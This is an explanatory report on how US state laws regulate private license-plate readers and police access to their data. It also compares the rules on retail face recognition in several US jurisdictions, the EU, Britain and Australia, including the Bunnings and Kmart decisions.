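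A future court would also have to decide whether it matters that an HOA shares its records voluntarily. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police used legal orders to make companies hand over data. Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", but officers with a standing login to an HOA's records don't have to demand anything. She also rejected the idea that phone data can be "freely passed on to the government" just because a company holds it. If the Fourth Amendment didn't apply to voluntary sharing, a police department that needed a warrant to search its own cameras might not need one to search the cameras at the Lowe's across the street.

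Even if drivers win on the constitutional question, courts often admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under the law as they understood it, and the Fourth Circuit may uphold Chatrie's conviction for that reason. A driver who is never charged has no evidence to suppress and would have to bring a civil suit, as Schmidt and Arrington did.

### The claim that recording plates is free speech

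The Constitution can also protect the camera's owner. Courts have generally treated taking photographs in public as speech under the First Amendment, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. A company can therefore argue that photographing a plate on a public street, noting its location and selling the record are protected.

Digital Recognition Network, which collects plate reads from tow trucks and other vehicles, made this free-speech argument against two states that had restricted private plate readers in 2013. It and Vigilant sued Utah in early 2014. Utah's legislature then changed the law to allow more private use, and the companies dropped the case before a court ruled on the speech claim.

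The Arkansas suit failed for a procedural reason. The company had sued the governor and the attorney general, but the state's law left enforcement to private lawsuits by people harmed by violations. In *Digital Recognition Network v. Hutchinson* (2015), the Eighth Circuit held that the company could not sue officials who had no power to enforce the law. To get a ruling on its speech claim, the company might have had to wait for a driver to sue it, then raise the First Amendment as a defense.

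A state defending such a law could argue that it regulates automated tracking rather than expression. A person who photographs one car may want to say something about it, but a towing company that logs every plate its trucks pass is compiling a database. This distinction is imperfect because newspapers also compile databases. A more promising defense is that a narrow law can satisfy the First Amendment even if it applies. An Illinois judge used this reasoning in 2021 when refusing to dismiss a suit against Clearview AI, a face recognition company, under the state's biometric privacy law.

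Whether a law survives a constitutional challenge may therefore depend on what it restricts. A complete ban on private plate readers would be the most vulnerable, and a short retention period would be easier to defend. Limiting what the state's own police can search carries the least risk, because an HOA could still photograph every car at its gate.

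## Which American laws reach private license-plate readers, and what would close the gaps?

State legislatures can regulate an HOA's cameras even where the Constitution does not, but few have done so. In September 2025 the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association found plate-reader rules in 23 states, but most of those rules applied only to police or other public bodies. Arkansas, California, Illinois and Tennessee regulated private owners generally. Minnesota's law applied to private owners only if law enforcement used their data, and Maine was the only state that did not permit private use.

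Washington, Oregon and Connecticut passed plate-reader laws in 2026, which brings the number of states with such laws to at least 26 if none of the earlier ones has lapsed. All three laws deal mainly with police and the companies that supply them, so the number of states with general rules for private owners still appears to be four. Counts depend on what qualifies as a rule, and Land Line's *More states adopt rules on license plate readers* (August 2025) cited a National Conference of State Legislatures tally of only 16 states.

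Private owners can face much looser rules than police. Police in New Hampshire must generally delete a plate read within three minutes. The law does not apply to private owners, so an HOA there could keep a record of the same car for years.

Lawmakers can put duties on the camera's owner, the vendor, or the police who want the data. Limiting police searches doesn't stop a board member from looking up a neighbor, and rules for owners may do little to prevent a vendor's employee from opening a customer's camera for a sales demonstration.

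### Rules for owners

California allows private owners to use plate readers, but since 2016 it has required them to have a written policy for doing so. An HOA or business must state in the policy what the system is for, who may use it, how it trains those users, when it shares data and how long it keeps the records. It must make the policy public and post it on its website if it has one. It must also keep the data reasonably secure and log every lookup, including the user, time, purpose and plate.

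The duty to have a policy is fairly easy to enforce because anyone can check whether one exists. Checking whether board members follow it is much harder, because the law does not give drivers access to the log. The law also sets no maximum retention period for private owners, and California's 60-day limit applies only to the highway patrol.

California law also sets stricter sharing rules for public agencies than for private camera owners. A public agency can share plate data only with another public agency in the state. Brentwood's police therefore cannot give their data to a private company or a federal agency, but the Shadow Lake association, a few streets away, can do so if its own policy allows it.

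A driver harmed by a violation can sue anyone who knowingly caused the harm. A court can award at least $2,500, plus legal fees, and can add punitive damages for willful or reckless violations. If ten drivers each won the minimum, an HOA would owe $25,000 in damages, more than twice the yearly price of four cameras. Drivers must still show harm, but the 2026 ruling that let a customer sue a parking company over a missing policy suggests this may not be very difficult.

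Some of the biggest users of plate data can avoid these duties. California has separate rules for "end-users", who search data that someone else may have collected, but those rules exempt financial companies already regulated under federal financial-privacy law. The exemption could well cover a lender looking for a car to repossess.

Arkansas banned private plate readers in 2013, with exceptions for purposes such as parking enforcement, but loosened the law in 2025. Since August 4 of that year, private landowners, leaseholders and businesses have been able to use them to promote public safety, deter crime and monitor access to their property. State senator Ben Gilmore, who argued for the change, told colleagues that organized thieves were "hitting store, after store, after store", according to Land Line. An HOA that owns the land at its entrance should qualify as a landowner, but an informal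 group of neighbors that owns no land might not.

Private owners of plate readers in Arkansas must delete plate data after 60 days, while police and other permitted users may keep it for 150. Lowe's, which usually keeps plate data for 90 days, would have to delete it sooner there. Private owners also may not sell, trade or exchange the data for a commercial purpose, although they can hire a company to analyze it for security. Retailers that pool plate records through Flock's Business Network might have to argue that this is not a commercial exchange.

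Every six months, the owner of a license-plate reader in Arkansas must count the plates scanned and the matches confirmed, and the chairs of the state's Legislative Council can ask for the figures. These totals wouldn't reveal that a manager had been tracking an ex-wife. A driver who discovers such tracking can sue for actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater, and the attorney general can also take the owner to court.

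Police in Arkansas need a subpoena to force the private owner of a plate reader to release its data. A subpoena generally requires less evidence than a warrant. An owner who wants to help can probably hand over the data without a subpoena, because the state lets owners disclose plate data whenever the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act would permit it, and that act has a broad exception for government agencies.

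In Illinois, anyone who operates a plate reader, including a store, must get a written declaration from an out-of-state police agency before sharing data with it. The agency must promise not to use the data to enforce laws against reproductive health care that is legal in Illinois, or to investigate people over their immigration status.

The Lowe's stores in Danville and Forsyth, Illinois, that gave the sheriff in Johnson County, Texas, access to their cameras should therefore have had a declaration from that office. The sheriff's records do not show whether they had one. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association lists no specific penalty for breaking the Illinois rule, so a store that gave access without a declaration might face little legal risk.

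Tennessee's narrower rule for private owners requires a commercial parking lot to post a sign, with wording the state prescribes, before it uses a plate reader. The sign at least tells drivers that the camera is there, but the rule probably doesn't cover a subdivision's gate.

Maine's ban is the simplest rule. Only police and certain state agencies may use plate readers, and anyone else who uses one commits a Class E crime, the state's least serious category. The ban would be hard to enforce against someone running plate-reading software on an ordinary security camera. It also forbids uses that few people would object to, such as opening a gate for residents' cars.

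### Rules for vendors

A legal duty on one large vendor can cover thousands of cameras. Oregon's Senate Bill 1516, which took effect on March 31, 2026, lets people sue vendors that sell, disclose or share plate data "intentionally or with gross negligence". Vendors must also give their police customers monthly and quarterly audits that list the purpose of each search and any other agency that asked for it. The public can read the audits with personal details removed, according to Nanguneri's *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (2026).

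Ky Fireside, an activist who took part in a legislative working group on plate readers, doubted that many people could afford to sue. Fireside expected to need "very powerful lawyers" willing to work for a share of the winnings. The audits may matter more since, according to Fireside, members of the public, not internal investigators, had found every misuse the activists knew of.

The law also requires end-to-end encryption but does not define it. The term usually means that only the sender and the recipient can read the data. A vendor that could not read plate records would struggle to search them on its own servers, so vendors have a strong reason to prefer a looser definition.

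Flock has praised the law as Oregon's first comprehensive framework for plate readers. The audits go to police agencies, and it is unclear whether a driver could sue over data from an HOA's camera. If drivers cannot, the same company could owe Oregonians different duties for two identical cameras on the same road.

Texas, by contrast, regulates the private side of Flock's business through a licensing law for private investigators. The state's *Occupations Code* requires a license for companies whose business is to obtain or supply information about crimes, stolen property or people's movements. It separately covers companies that track vehicles electronically, unless they do so for criminal justice purposes on behalf of a government. That exception, which appears only in the vehicle-tracking clause, helps explain why the dispute centered on HOAs and businesses.

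On July 10, 2024, the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS) sent Flock a cease-and-desist letter for operating without a license. DPS threatened civil penalties and a referral to prosecutors, according to the Houston Chronicle's *Department of Public Safety Puts Flock Safety on Notice* (2024). Byron Schirmbeck, a Baytown resident, had filed a complaint in May, mainly about Flock's work for police. He said DPS had already found that the company lacked a license to serve private customers, according to FOX 26's *Texas DPS sends cease and desist to Flock Safety*.

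Flock said it had started its application as soon as DPS told it which license it needed, and that its customers had noticed no change in service. It later announced that it had obtained the license, according to KHOU 11's *Company operating popular automatic license plate readers completes certification*. It had operated without one since 2019.

Flock ran into trouble again in August 2025, when DPS suspended its license because the company had not kept up proof of liability insurance. The license expired in October while still suspended. DPS lifted the suspension on November 12 and issued a new license on December 4, valid through September 30, 2026. These dates come from a Houston Chronicle report quoted in *DPS investigating Flock*, a post on the Texas politics blog Off the Kuff.

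Flock called the lapse an "administrative error", but that December DPS confirmed it was investigating the company (Lodhia, 2025, *DPS says it is investigating Flock Safety camera company*). DPS does not appear to have announced a result since, or said whether it renewed the license after September 2026.

The license would do little to protect drivers even if Flock had always held one. Applicants must show three years of relevant experience and pass an exam on state law, but the licensing requirements do not limit how long a vendor can keep plate data or whom an HOA can share it with. But the suspension gave Texas a way to threaten Flock's private business. One activist argued that courts might throw out evidence from the unlicensed period, though no court is known to have done so.

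### Rules for police access

Washington State restricts police access to privately held plate data. Section 5(4) of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) allows a public agency to obtain such data "only pursuant to a valid, court-issued, probable cause warrant". The law took effect on March 30, 2026, after passing the House 84–10 and the Senate 39–10.

Police in Washington therefore need more than the owner's permission. They could not accept the kind of continuous access that the Lowe's in Waterford, Connecticut, gave its local police. Hot-list alerts from an HOA's camera would also be hard to reconcile with the law, since an officer cannot get a warrant for a sighting that has not happened yet.

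The wording also causes problems in simpler cases. If a burglar's van passes an HOA's gate and the manager emails the clip to a detective, the detective has arguably obtained private plate data without a warrant. The section makes no exception for victims who volunteer evidence or for emergencies such as a kidnapping. Police could argue that to "obtain" data means to seek it out, so opening an email doesn't count.

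Police who break the warrant rule may still be able to use the evidence they find. The law keeps evidence out of court if an agency knowingly violated section 3, which limits what it can use plate readers for, but the warrant rule is in section 5. An officer who searched an HOA's records without a warrant to find a stolen car would violate section 5 but might have a purpose that section 3 permits. The driver could still sue for damages and ask a court to exclude the evidence under the state constitution.

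Departments must log each search with the officer's name, the case number and the location of the cameras, keep the log for two years and audit it every year, so violations should leave a record. The log should show whether an officer used an HOA's cameras, but it might not include an emailed clip or a phone call to a board member.

The biggest gap concerns out-of-state and federal agencies. The law defines an agency as a state or local body, apparently meaning one in Washington, given the context. A Texas sheriff or an immigration agent could still ask a Washington HOA for its records, and section 5(4) does not require the HOA to refuse. Illinois's declaration rule would help with the sheriff because it puts the duty on the owner. A rule against volunteering data to federal agents would be more open to legal challenge because states have limited power to interfere with federal enforcement.

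Section 10 could apply directly to private owners, because it makes it a crime for "any person" to willfully use a plate reader for a purpose the law does not authorize. The law authorizes no private purposes, so a literal reading would make every HOA plate reader illegal. A court would probably read the clause more narrowly, because the rest of the law deals with agencies and their vendors, and legislators who wanted to ban private plate readers would most likely have said so.

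Utah took a similar approach before Washington, barring government bodies from obtaining or using private plate data without a warrant or court order, according to the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association.

Connecticut's law, in force since October 1, 2026, is weaker on this point. It covers public agencies and their vendors. Chen's (2026) summary for the state legislature, *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*, mentions no warrant requirement for getting data from a private owner.

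The law does limit what police can do with private data once they have it. An agency can generally keep plate data for only 21 days, "regardless of how it was acquired", so the limit should cover a clip from Home Depot as well as the department's own records. Police can keep data longer for an active criminal investigation if a supervisor approves. They need reasonable suspicion of a crime to search for a plate in a criminal investigation, and they cannot use the data for immigration enforcement.

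Connecticut agencies also may not get plate data through a sharing network unless its participants sign a declaration that they will follow the state's rules. If Flock's links between stores and police count as such a network, Lowe's might have to sign one. The 21-day limit does not bind Lowe's, so police could go back to the store for records they would have had to delete.

People can sue a Connecticut agency to stop a violation, but Chen doesn't describe a right to collect damages from it. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation from a vendor that works for an agency. These rules don't cover a vendor that sells only to shops and HOAs.

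### Proposals to close the gaps

The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026), written for state legislatures, contains a warrant rule much like Washington's but is stricter in two ways. Government bodies could not "purchase, obtain, receive, or use" private plate data without a warrant, so police could not argue that they had merely received an email. Courts would also have to exclude evidence from any violation, unless that evidence helped a criminal defendant. Anyone harmed by a violation could claim at least $1,000.

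The bill would make public agencies delete most plate data after 48 hours but sets no such limit for private owners. The ACLU's *Local Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026), written for cities, has no clause on private data. A city that adopted it would restrict the purposes for which its police could search an HOA's cameras, but would not require them to get a warrant.

Lawmakers could also require private owners to register their systems or delete data sooner, require vendors to turn off data sharing by default, or require HOA boards to hold a member vote. The table compares these options with a warrant rule.

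| Proposal | Whom it reaches | Cost to a small buyer | Way around it | How a violation would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant for private data | State and local police | None | Ask an outside agency to run the search | Police logs, or a challenge in a criminal case |
| Registration | All private owners | A form and perhaps a fee | Run plate-reading software on an ordinary camera | Comparing the register with vendors' customer lists |
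| Short retention | Owners and vendors | Loss of older records | Download the records first | Inspecting the vendor's settings and download logs |
| Sharing off by default | Vendors | A few minutes to turn sharing on | Approve every police request | Vendor's record of changes to settings |
| Member vote | HOA boards | A ballot | Buy through a separate company | Owners notice that nobody asked them |

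Registration would be most useful where nobody knows who owns a camera, as in Millcreek, Utah. Washington already makes public agencies register their plate readers with the attorney general, and a state could extend that duty to private owners. Registration would work better if vendors also had to report who their customers are, because a small shop may never hear of the requirement. A public map of every private camera would help worried drivers, but it would also help vandals and burglars, so the state could keep the full list confidential and identify a particular camera's owner to anyone who asks.

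A short retention period would protect people from the widest range of misuse, because no board member, officer or hacker can search a deleted record. A resident who passes the gate twice a day has 120 records on file under Arkansas's 60-day limit and 60 under Flock's old 30-day default. A seven-day limit would reduce that to 14, and a 48-hour limit to 4. Seven days would be long enough for most burglaries that residents notice quickly, but not for one that an owner discovers after a summer away.

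Keeping sharing off by default would change less, since Flock says it already does this for private customers, and Lowe's still shared widely. If each sharing permission expired after a year, owners would have to reconsider it, though a company could still renew all its permissions at once. Washington's law bars vendors from changing an agency's sharing settings without its knowledge or consent, and extending that protection to HOAs and shops would not burden them.

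A member vote would address the complaint at Shadow Lake that nobody had consulted the residents, but it would not help tenants, visitors or shoppers. If the vote went against cameras, residents who wanted them could still form a company to buy them, provided they had somewhere to install them.

None of these measures would reliably catch a board member who spies on a neighbor. Someone outside the board has to see the search log. A state could require vendors to send every owner in an HOA a quarterly list of who searched the system and why, with the plate numbers removed. Flock already logs searches, so the cost should be low. A board member could enter a false reason, but neighbors might still question an unusually high number of searches, such as 40 in a month.

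If a state could adopt only two of these measures, a warrant rule and a seven-day limit would probably protect people most. The warrant rule limits police access to every private camera in the state without costing owners anything, and the seven-day limit also protects people from the owner. The warrant rule should include exceptions for emergencies and for owners who volunteer a clip of a crime on their property. Minnesota's rule against using plate readers to track suspects without a warrant already has an emergency exception.

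### Objections from police, vendors and owners

Police argue that restrictions will keep them from solving some cases. California Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument in October 2025, when he vetoed a bill that would have required police to delete some plate data within 60 days and undergo random state audits. States Newsroom's *Despite widespread interest, only 3 states passed license plate reader laws* (2025) reports that he gave examples of how the bill could impede investigations.

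Private cameras help in serious cases. KHOU 11 reported that police in Sugar Land, Texas, used data from an HOA's camera to help find a suspect in the death of a teacher. A warrant requirement might have delayed them by some hours but probably would not have stopped them, because police investigating a death can usually explain to a judge why they want one camera's records for a particular evening. They would find it much harder to justify searching the camera records of every store in the state for a plate on a hunch, and the requirement is largely meant to prevent such searches.

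The ACLU's local bill would require an outside agency's request to specify a camera, or an area of no more than one square mile, and a period of no more than 48 hours. A state could narrow warrants to search private cameras by setting the same limits.

Vendors have a commercial reason to oppose warrant rules, because an HOA that cannot connect its cameras to the police has less reason to lease them. They can also object to following different rules in each state, and they can challenge limits on collecting plate data as violations of the First Amendment. Flock's reaction to Oregon's law suggests that it does not oppose all regulation, but that law left its main business intact.

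Property owners can argue that they own the camera, the land and the footage. Complaints from residents in Brentwood and Magnolia are evidence against a claim by Marvin Kelly, a board member of a Houston-area HOA, who told FOX 26 that the only person who would oppose the cameras "would be someone committing a crime". Owners have a better argument about cost. A volunteer board in California that forgets to post a policy could face claims for thousands of dollars, which the homeowners would pay. A state could give small owners 30 days to correct a missing policy before anyone could sue, but allow immediate suits over deliberate misuse.

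Texas may be the next large state to decide whether to restrict plate readers. Two bills to limit police use of them got no hearing in 2025, and the legislature meets again in January 2027. The state Republican Party's 2026 platform calls for a ban on plate readers, but only for state and local government. Governor Greg Abbott has stopped state agencies from funding Flock cameras and said that private persons should not have access to them, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Confronts Flock Camera Surveillance*. He may have meant that HOAs should not own the cameras, or only that private people should not be able to search those owned by police. If Texas banned only government cameras, the readers at Home Depot and in Houston's subdivisions would remain, and police would have more reason to ask for data from them.

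## Which laws govern face recognition by private businesses?

To compare customers' faces with a watchlist, a shop in Chicago needs a written release from every customer, and a shop in New York City needs a sign at the door. Shops in Portland, Oregon, may not use the technology at all. About 20 US states have general privacy laws that treat face templates as sensitive data, but most of these laws exempt small businesses. Where no more specific law applies, the main limit is consumer protection law, which the FTC used against Rite Aid.

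Elsewhere, a shop usually has to justify face recognition under a national privacy law. The table shows what a small shop must do in each place to use face recognition to catch thieves.

| Place | What the shop must do | Who can enforce the rule | Possible cost of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Get a written release from each person | People whose faces it scans | $1,000 or $5,000 per person |
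| New York City | Post a sign at each customer entrance | Customers | $500, after 30 days to put up the sign |
| Portland, Oregon | Not use face recognition | People harmed by a violation | $1,000 a day, or actual damages if higher |
| Washington State | Very little, if the aim is to prevent theft | Attorney general, and consumers under one law | Depends on the law |
| European Union | Get explicit consent, or find a law that permits the use | National regulators and courts | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales |
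| Britain | Show that scanning is necessary to prevent crime | Information Commissioner and courts | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide sales |
| Australia | Often nothing, if yearly sales are A$3 million or less | Federal privacy regulator | Orders, and fines for serious breaches |
| New Zealand | Show that scanning is effective, necessary and proportionate, and tell customers | Privacy Commissioner and a tribunal | Orders and damages |

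### Illinois: consent and private lawsuits

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, applies to private businesses of any size, except banks and other financial institutions that federal privacy law covers. Before a shop scans a customer's face, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and the customer must sign a release. The shop must also publish a schedule for deleting the data.

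The act has no exception for preventing theft, so a watchlist is close to impossible. The shop would have to scan everyone to find a shoplifter, and shoplifters won't sign a release allowing the scan.

No agency inspects shops, but people can sue a business for $1,000 if it broke the law negligently, or $5,000 if it did so recklessly or on purpose. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they do not need to show any harm beyond the violation itself. It held in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion.

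Legislators responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind. They also confirmed that an electronic signature is enough. If a shop negligently scanned 2,000 regular customers once a week for a year, the court's reading would have let those customers claim $104 million together, though judges could award less. They could now claim $2 million, which would still put most small shops out of business.

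Recent retail cases involve large chains. In August 2025 a shopper sued Home Depot, alleging that a self-checkout machine in Chicago had scanned his face without his consent. A year later, customers sued Walmart over voiceprints, which the act treats the same way as face scans. They allege that callers hear only that Walmart may record their voices for "business purposes, including fraud prevention" (Robert, 2026, *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints*). If that notice is too vague for a phone call, a sign about "security cameras" would also be too vague for face recognition.

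The act has changed what vendors sell. Clearview AI, which built its face database from photos on the internet, agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop selling most private businesses access to it nationwide. Ring launched a doorbell feature called Familiar Faces in late 2025 but did not offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, which all have strict biometric laws. A small shop in Illinois may therefore comply because its vendor doesn't offer face recognition there.

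People elsewhere have a harder time in court. Amazon and Ring have asked a judge to dismiss a suit over Familiar Faces, arguing that the plaintiffs have not shown that the feature processed their faces. They also argue that the plaintiffs cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that legislators did not authorize (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). A shopper who suspects a corner store of scanning faces would have the same trouble proving that its camera had scanned theirs.

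It is unclear how many small shops in Illinois obey the act. Lawyers who are paid a share of the winnings prefer to sue businesses with many customers and plenty of money, so the absence of suits against small shops is weak evidence that they comply.

### New York City: a sign at the door

Since July 2021, New York City has required shops, restaurants and entertainment venues to post a sign near every customer entrance if they collect customers' biometric data. These businesses may not sell the data or otherwise profit from sharing it. A shop that posts the sign does not need customers' consent, and it does not have to explain how someone gets onto its watchlist or how long it keeps their face data.

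The city leaves enforcement to customers. Someone who finds a sign missing must first notify the shop in writing, and can sue for $500 only if the shop doesn't fix the problem within 30 days. A small shop can therefore ignore the rule until someone complains, then put up a sign at almost no cost. Without a sign, the customer also has to find out some other way that the shop uses face recognition.

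Posting signs can still cause trouble for a business. In January 2026, shoppers at Wegmans supermarkets in New York City noticed signs saying that the chain collected biometric data, including data on faces, eyes and voices. The signs were inaccurate, and they started a public argument about a system that shoppers might otherwise never have noticed. After the news spread, Wegmans said that it used only face recognition, in a small fraction of its stores with a higher security risk, and did not share the data with other companies.

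A federal judge has read the ban on profiting from the data narrowly. Visitors to Madison Square Garden sued its owner, arguing that the company profited from face data it shared with a vendor to keep out opposing lawyers. The judge dismissed that claim in 2024 because the company had not profited from the sharing itself.

Some council members want to go further. Shahana Hanif sponsored bills in 2023 and 2024 to stop businesses from using face recognition to identify customers. Both lapsed, the second at the end of 2025, so supporters had to start again with the new council, which took office just as the Wegmans signs made news.

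### Portland: a ban

Portland's ban, which took effect in January 2021, forbids private businesses to use face recognition in places of public accommodation, which include shops, hotels and restaurants. It makes exceptions for unlocking a personal or work device, for face detection in social media apps, and for complying with other laws. It makes no exception for preventing theft or for customers who consent.

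This ban is the easiest rule for a small shop to understand, and following it costs nothing. But its enforcement, like that of the Illinois act, depends on lawsuits by people who may not know a camera has scanned them. The ban probably does not apply at the gate of a private subdivision, because the public normally cannot enter.

A shopkeeper assaulted three times by the same man could fairly object that Portland's law makes no exception for serious cases. The shopkeeper could still give staff the man's photo and ask a court to order him to stay away. But staff change shifts and forget faces, and retailers elsewhere have persuaded a tribunal that this matters.

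### Washington State: an exception for shoplifting

Washington has had a biometric law since 2017, but it covers only data that a company collects for a "commercial purpose", which the law defines to exclude security purposes such as preventing shoplifting. A July 2026 headline in The Spokesman-Review called face recognition "virtually unregulated" in the state.

Washington's 2023 law on health data also covers biometric data, applies to small businesses and lets consumers sue. It does not restrict the use of data to prevent or respond to illegal activity, provided that the business can show this was its purpose. A Spokane shop that scanned faces to recognize its best customers would therefore face much more legal risk than one looking for thieves.

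### The European Union: Mercadona and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits businesses from processing biometric data to identify people. It allows exceptions for explicit consent and for a substantial public interest recognized by a specific, proportionate law. A shop's interest in reducing stock losses does not qualify, and small businesses are not exempt.

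Mercadona, Spain's largest supermarket chain, tested the limits of the public-interest exception in 2020, when it began using face recognition in 48 stores to find people whom courts had barred from its premises. Because a judge had ruled on each person, the watchlist was chosen far more carefully than Rite Aid's. Mercadona said the system deleted everyone else's data within 0.3 seconds.

In 2021 Spain's data protection regulator nevertheless found the system unlawful. Mercadona had processed the faces of everyone who walked in, including children, to enforce orders against a few offenders, and no Spanish law authorized a supermarket to do that. The company abandoned the system and paid €2.52 million, reduced from €3.15 million because it paid early. The fine was only about 0.01% of its yearly sales, so the ruling against the system probably mattered more than the fine.

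The EU's newer AI Act bans live face identification in public places only when it is used "for the purposes of law enforcement". The act defines law enforcement as work by the police and similar authorities, or on their behalf. The ban doesn't cover a supermarket looking for people who steal from it, but it might cover one that ran its cameras for the police.

Legislators limited the ban to police because the GDPR already restricts private businesses, while police work under a separate data law that gives them more freedom. The AI Act therefore does not forbid shops to use face recognition, but the GDPR still does in most cases. The AI Act also forbids anyone, including vendors, to build a face database by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security video. It classes face identification systems as high-risk, which creates duties for both developers and deployers.

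### Britain: the Facewatch investigation

Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 gives shops a legal ground that Mercadona lacked. It lets a business process sensitive data without consent if this is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts and serves a substantial public interest. This largely explains why Sainsbury's is expanding face recognition while Mercadona had to give it up.

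The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, investigated Facewatch and closed the case in March 2023 without a fine. It accepted that the company had a legitimate purpose in helping shops prevent crime. By then Facewatch had made changes, such as concentrating on repeat offenders and more serious offenses. The decision covered only Facewatch, so a subscribing shop of any size must still assess the privacy risks and justify its own use.

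This oversight does not appear to have discouraged retailers, as the technology has since spread quickly in Britain. A fine for one of the wrongful ejections might have more effect.

A legislative change that took effect in February 2026 slightly eased the rules for shops by making crime prevention a "recognised legitimate interest". A business that relies on it no longer has to weigh its own interests against the customer's when it handles ordinary personal data, but it must still meet the extra test for biometric data. A government consultation on a new legal framework for face recognition also closed in February 2026, but it was about law enforcement.

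### Australia: why Bunnings won and Kmart lost

Australian law treats a face template as sensitive information, which a business generally needs consent to collect. A sign is not usually enough to show consent, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide for retailers from the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). A gym could ask new members for consent when they join, but a shop that anyone can walk into needs an exception. The most relevant exceptions cover serious threats to safety and suspected unlawful activity. Under either, the shop must reasonably believe that collecting the data is necessary.

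The leading case involves the hardware chain Bunnings, which used face recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021 to spot repeat offenders. Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled in November 2024 that this was unlawful. On February 4, 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews federal decisions, reversed the most important part of that ruling and held that Bunnings did not need its customers' consent.

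The tribunal considered whether the system worked, whether something less intrusive would have been enough, and whether the benefit justified the intrusion. On the first point, it accepted that fewer violent incidents occurred when staff could remove a known offender early instead of confronting the person after a theft. The system could recognize only a small proportion of all offenders, but the tribunal did not think this made the system unsuitable.

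Bunnings won the argument over alternatives to face recognition largely because its stores are big, have several exits, let customers drive into some areas, and stock axes, screwdrivers and drills on their shelves. Security experts told the tribunal that no other measure would reliably pick out repeat offenders in such a place.

The company had records showing that staff in a store faced threats or abuse at least every two to three days. Within a few milliseconds, the system deleted the data of people who matched nobody, and a person checked each match before anyone acted on it.

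The tribunal still agreed with Kind that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the technology and should have carried out a formal, written risk assessment, as OAIC noted on the day of the decision. The tribunal also confirmed that holding someone's face data for milliseconds counts as collecting it, so a shop has to notify everyone who comes in, not only the people on its watchlist, and a general sign about video surveillance is not enough.

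Privacy Commissioner Kind did not appeal the Bunnings ruling. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she told retailers to treat it as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* expresses less confidence that retailers will follow this advice.

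Kmart, a discount chain with the same parent company as Bunnings, had a weaker case than Bunnings did. From June 2020 to July 2022 it ran face recognition in 28 stores, mainly to catch people who took goods off the shelves and asked for a refund. Cameras captured five or six images of each person at the entrance, and again if the person went to the returns counter. *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (Kind, 2025) ruled in August 2025 that this was unlawful.

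She accepted that the system could detect some kinds of refund fraud, but found that it missed others and had prevented very little fraud relative to the company's yearly revenue of more than A$9 billion. Kmart could instead have moved the returns counter to the front of the store, so that people seeking refunds could not pick up goods on the way, or put electronic tags on its stock. It could also have asked for a receipt, which it began doing for change-of-mind returns in 2024.

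Kmart had at least put up a sign that read, "This store has 24-hour CCTV coverage, which includes facial recognition technology." Kind still found that the company had not done enough to inform people. Among other things, she thought it should have told them that the purpose was to prevent refund fraud and that they might be refused a refund.

Kmart is challenging the decision, and the tribunal plans hearings for early 2027. A central question will probably be how well an alternative to face recognition has to work. Kmart argued that another method counts only if it is practicable and "equally effective". Kind rejected this argument, and the regulator's guide still rejects it. But the tribunal wrote in the Bunnings case that less intrusive methods "could not achieve the same outcome", which Kmart can quote in its favor.

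### The argument about staff safety

Retailers' strongest argument for face recognition is the threat of violence. Kmart told Kind that some people who attempted refund fraud had threatened or attacked employees, and that the system helped staff refuse refunds quickly and with evidence. One Kmart executive said customers' aggressive behavior rose significantly after the company began asking for receipts. In New Zealand, Woolworths' head of safety, Denva Wren, told a radio program that people were carrying weapons on ordinary shopping trips, "potentially even for self-defence", and producing them when staff approached (News Wire).

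Kind replied that refusing a refund can provoke a customer no matter how the shop detects the fraud. She added that a returns counter at the entrance would protect employees better, because they would have to refuse fewer people. Her argument is good for Kmart, which had set up its system to stop fraud and stressed safety later, but it would be poor for Bunnings, where well-documented violence was part of the reason for the system.

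The two decisions therefore conflict less than they seem to. Regulators and the tribunal agree that protecting staff can justify scanning everyone, and they expect records of actual incidents. The guide says that scanning every customer would not be proportionate for less serious conduct without violence or a pattern of repeat offending, so a shop dealing only with teenagers stealing chocolate bars probably could not justify it.

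### Did the Australian decisions change what shops do?

Kmart switched its system off on July 15, 2022, evidently because the regulator had opened an investigation four days earlier. Kmart lost the case three years later. Kind did not fine the company but ordered it not to resume the practice, to apologize on its website and in its stores, and to publish an account of what it had done.

Since the Bunnings ruling, retailers have moved toward wider use of face recognition. Bunnings plans to use it across the country, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026). The supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths have begun trials, and Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026) reports that these have prompted warnings about mistaken identity.

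Both sides claim public support. The Australian Retail Council says about 80% of shoppers are in favor, according to Biometric Update's *Australia clarifies when retailers can legally use facial recognition*. The regulator's survey found that the share of Australians who consider face recognition one of the biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026 (OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*). Both figures could be accurate, since a person can want stores to keep violent offenders out and still worry about the cameras.

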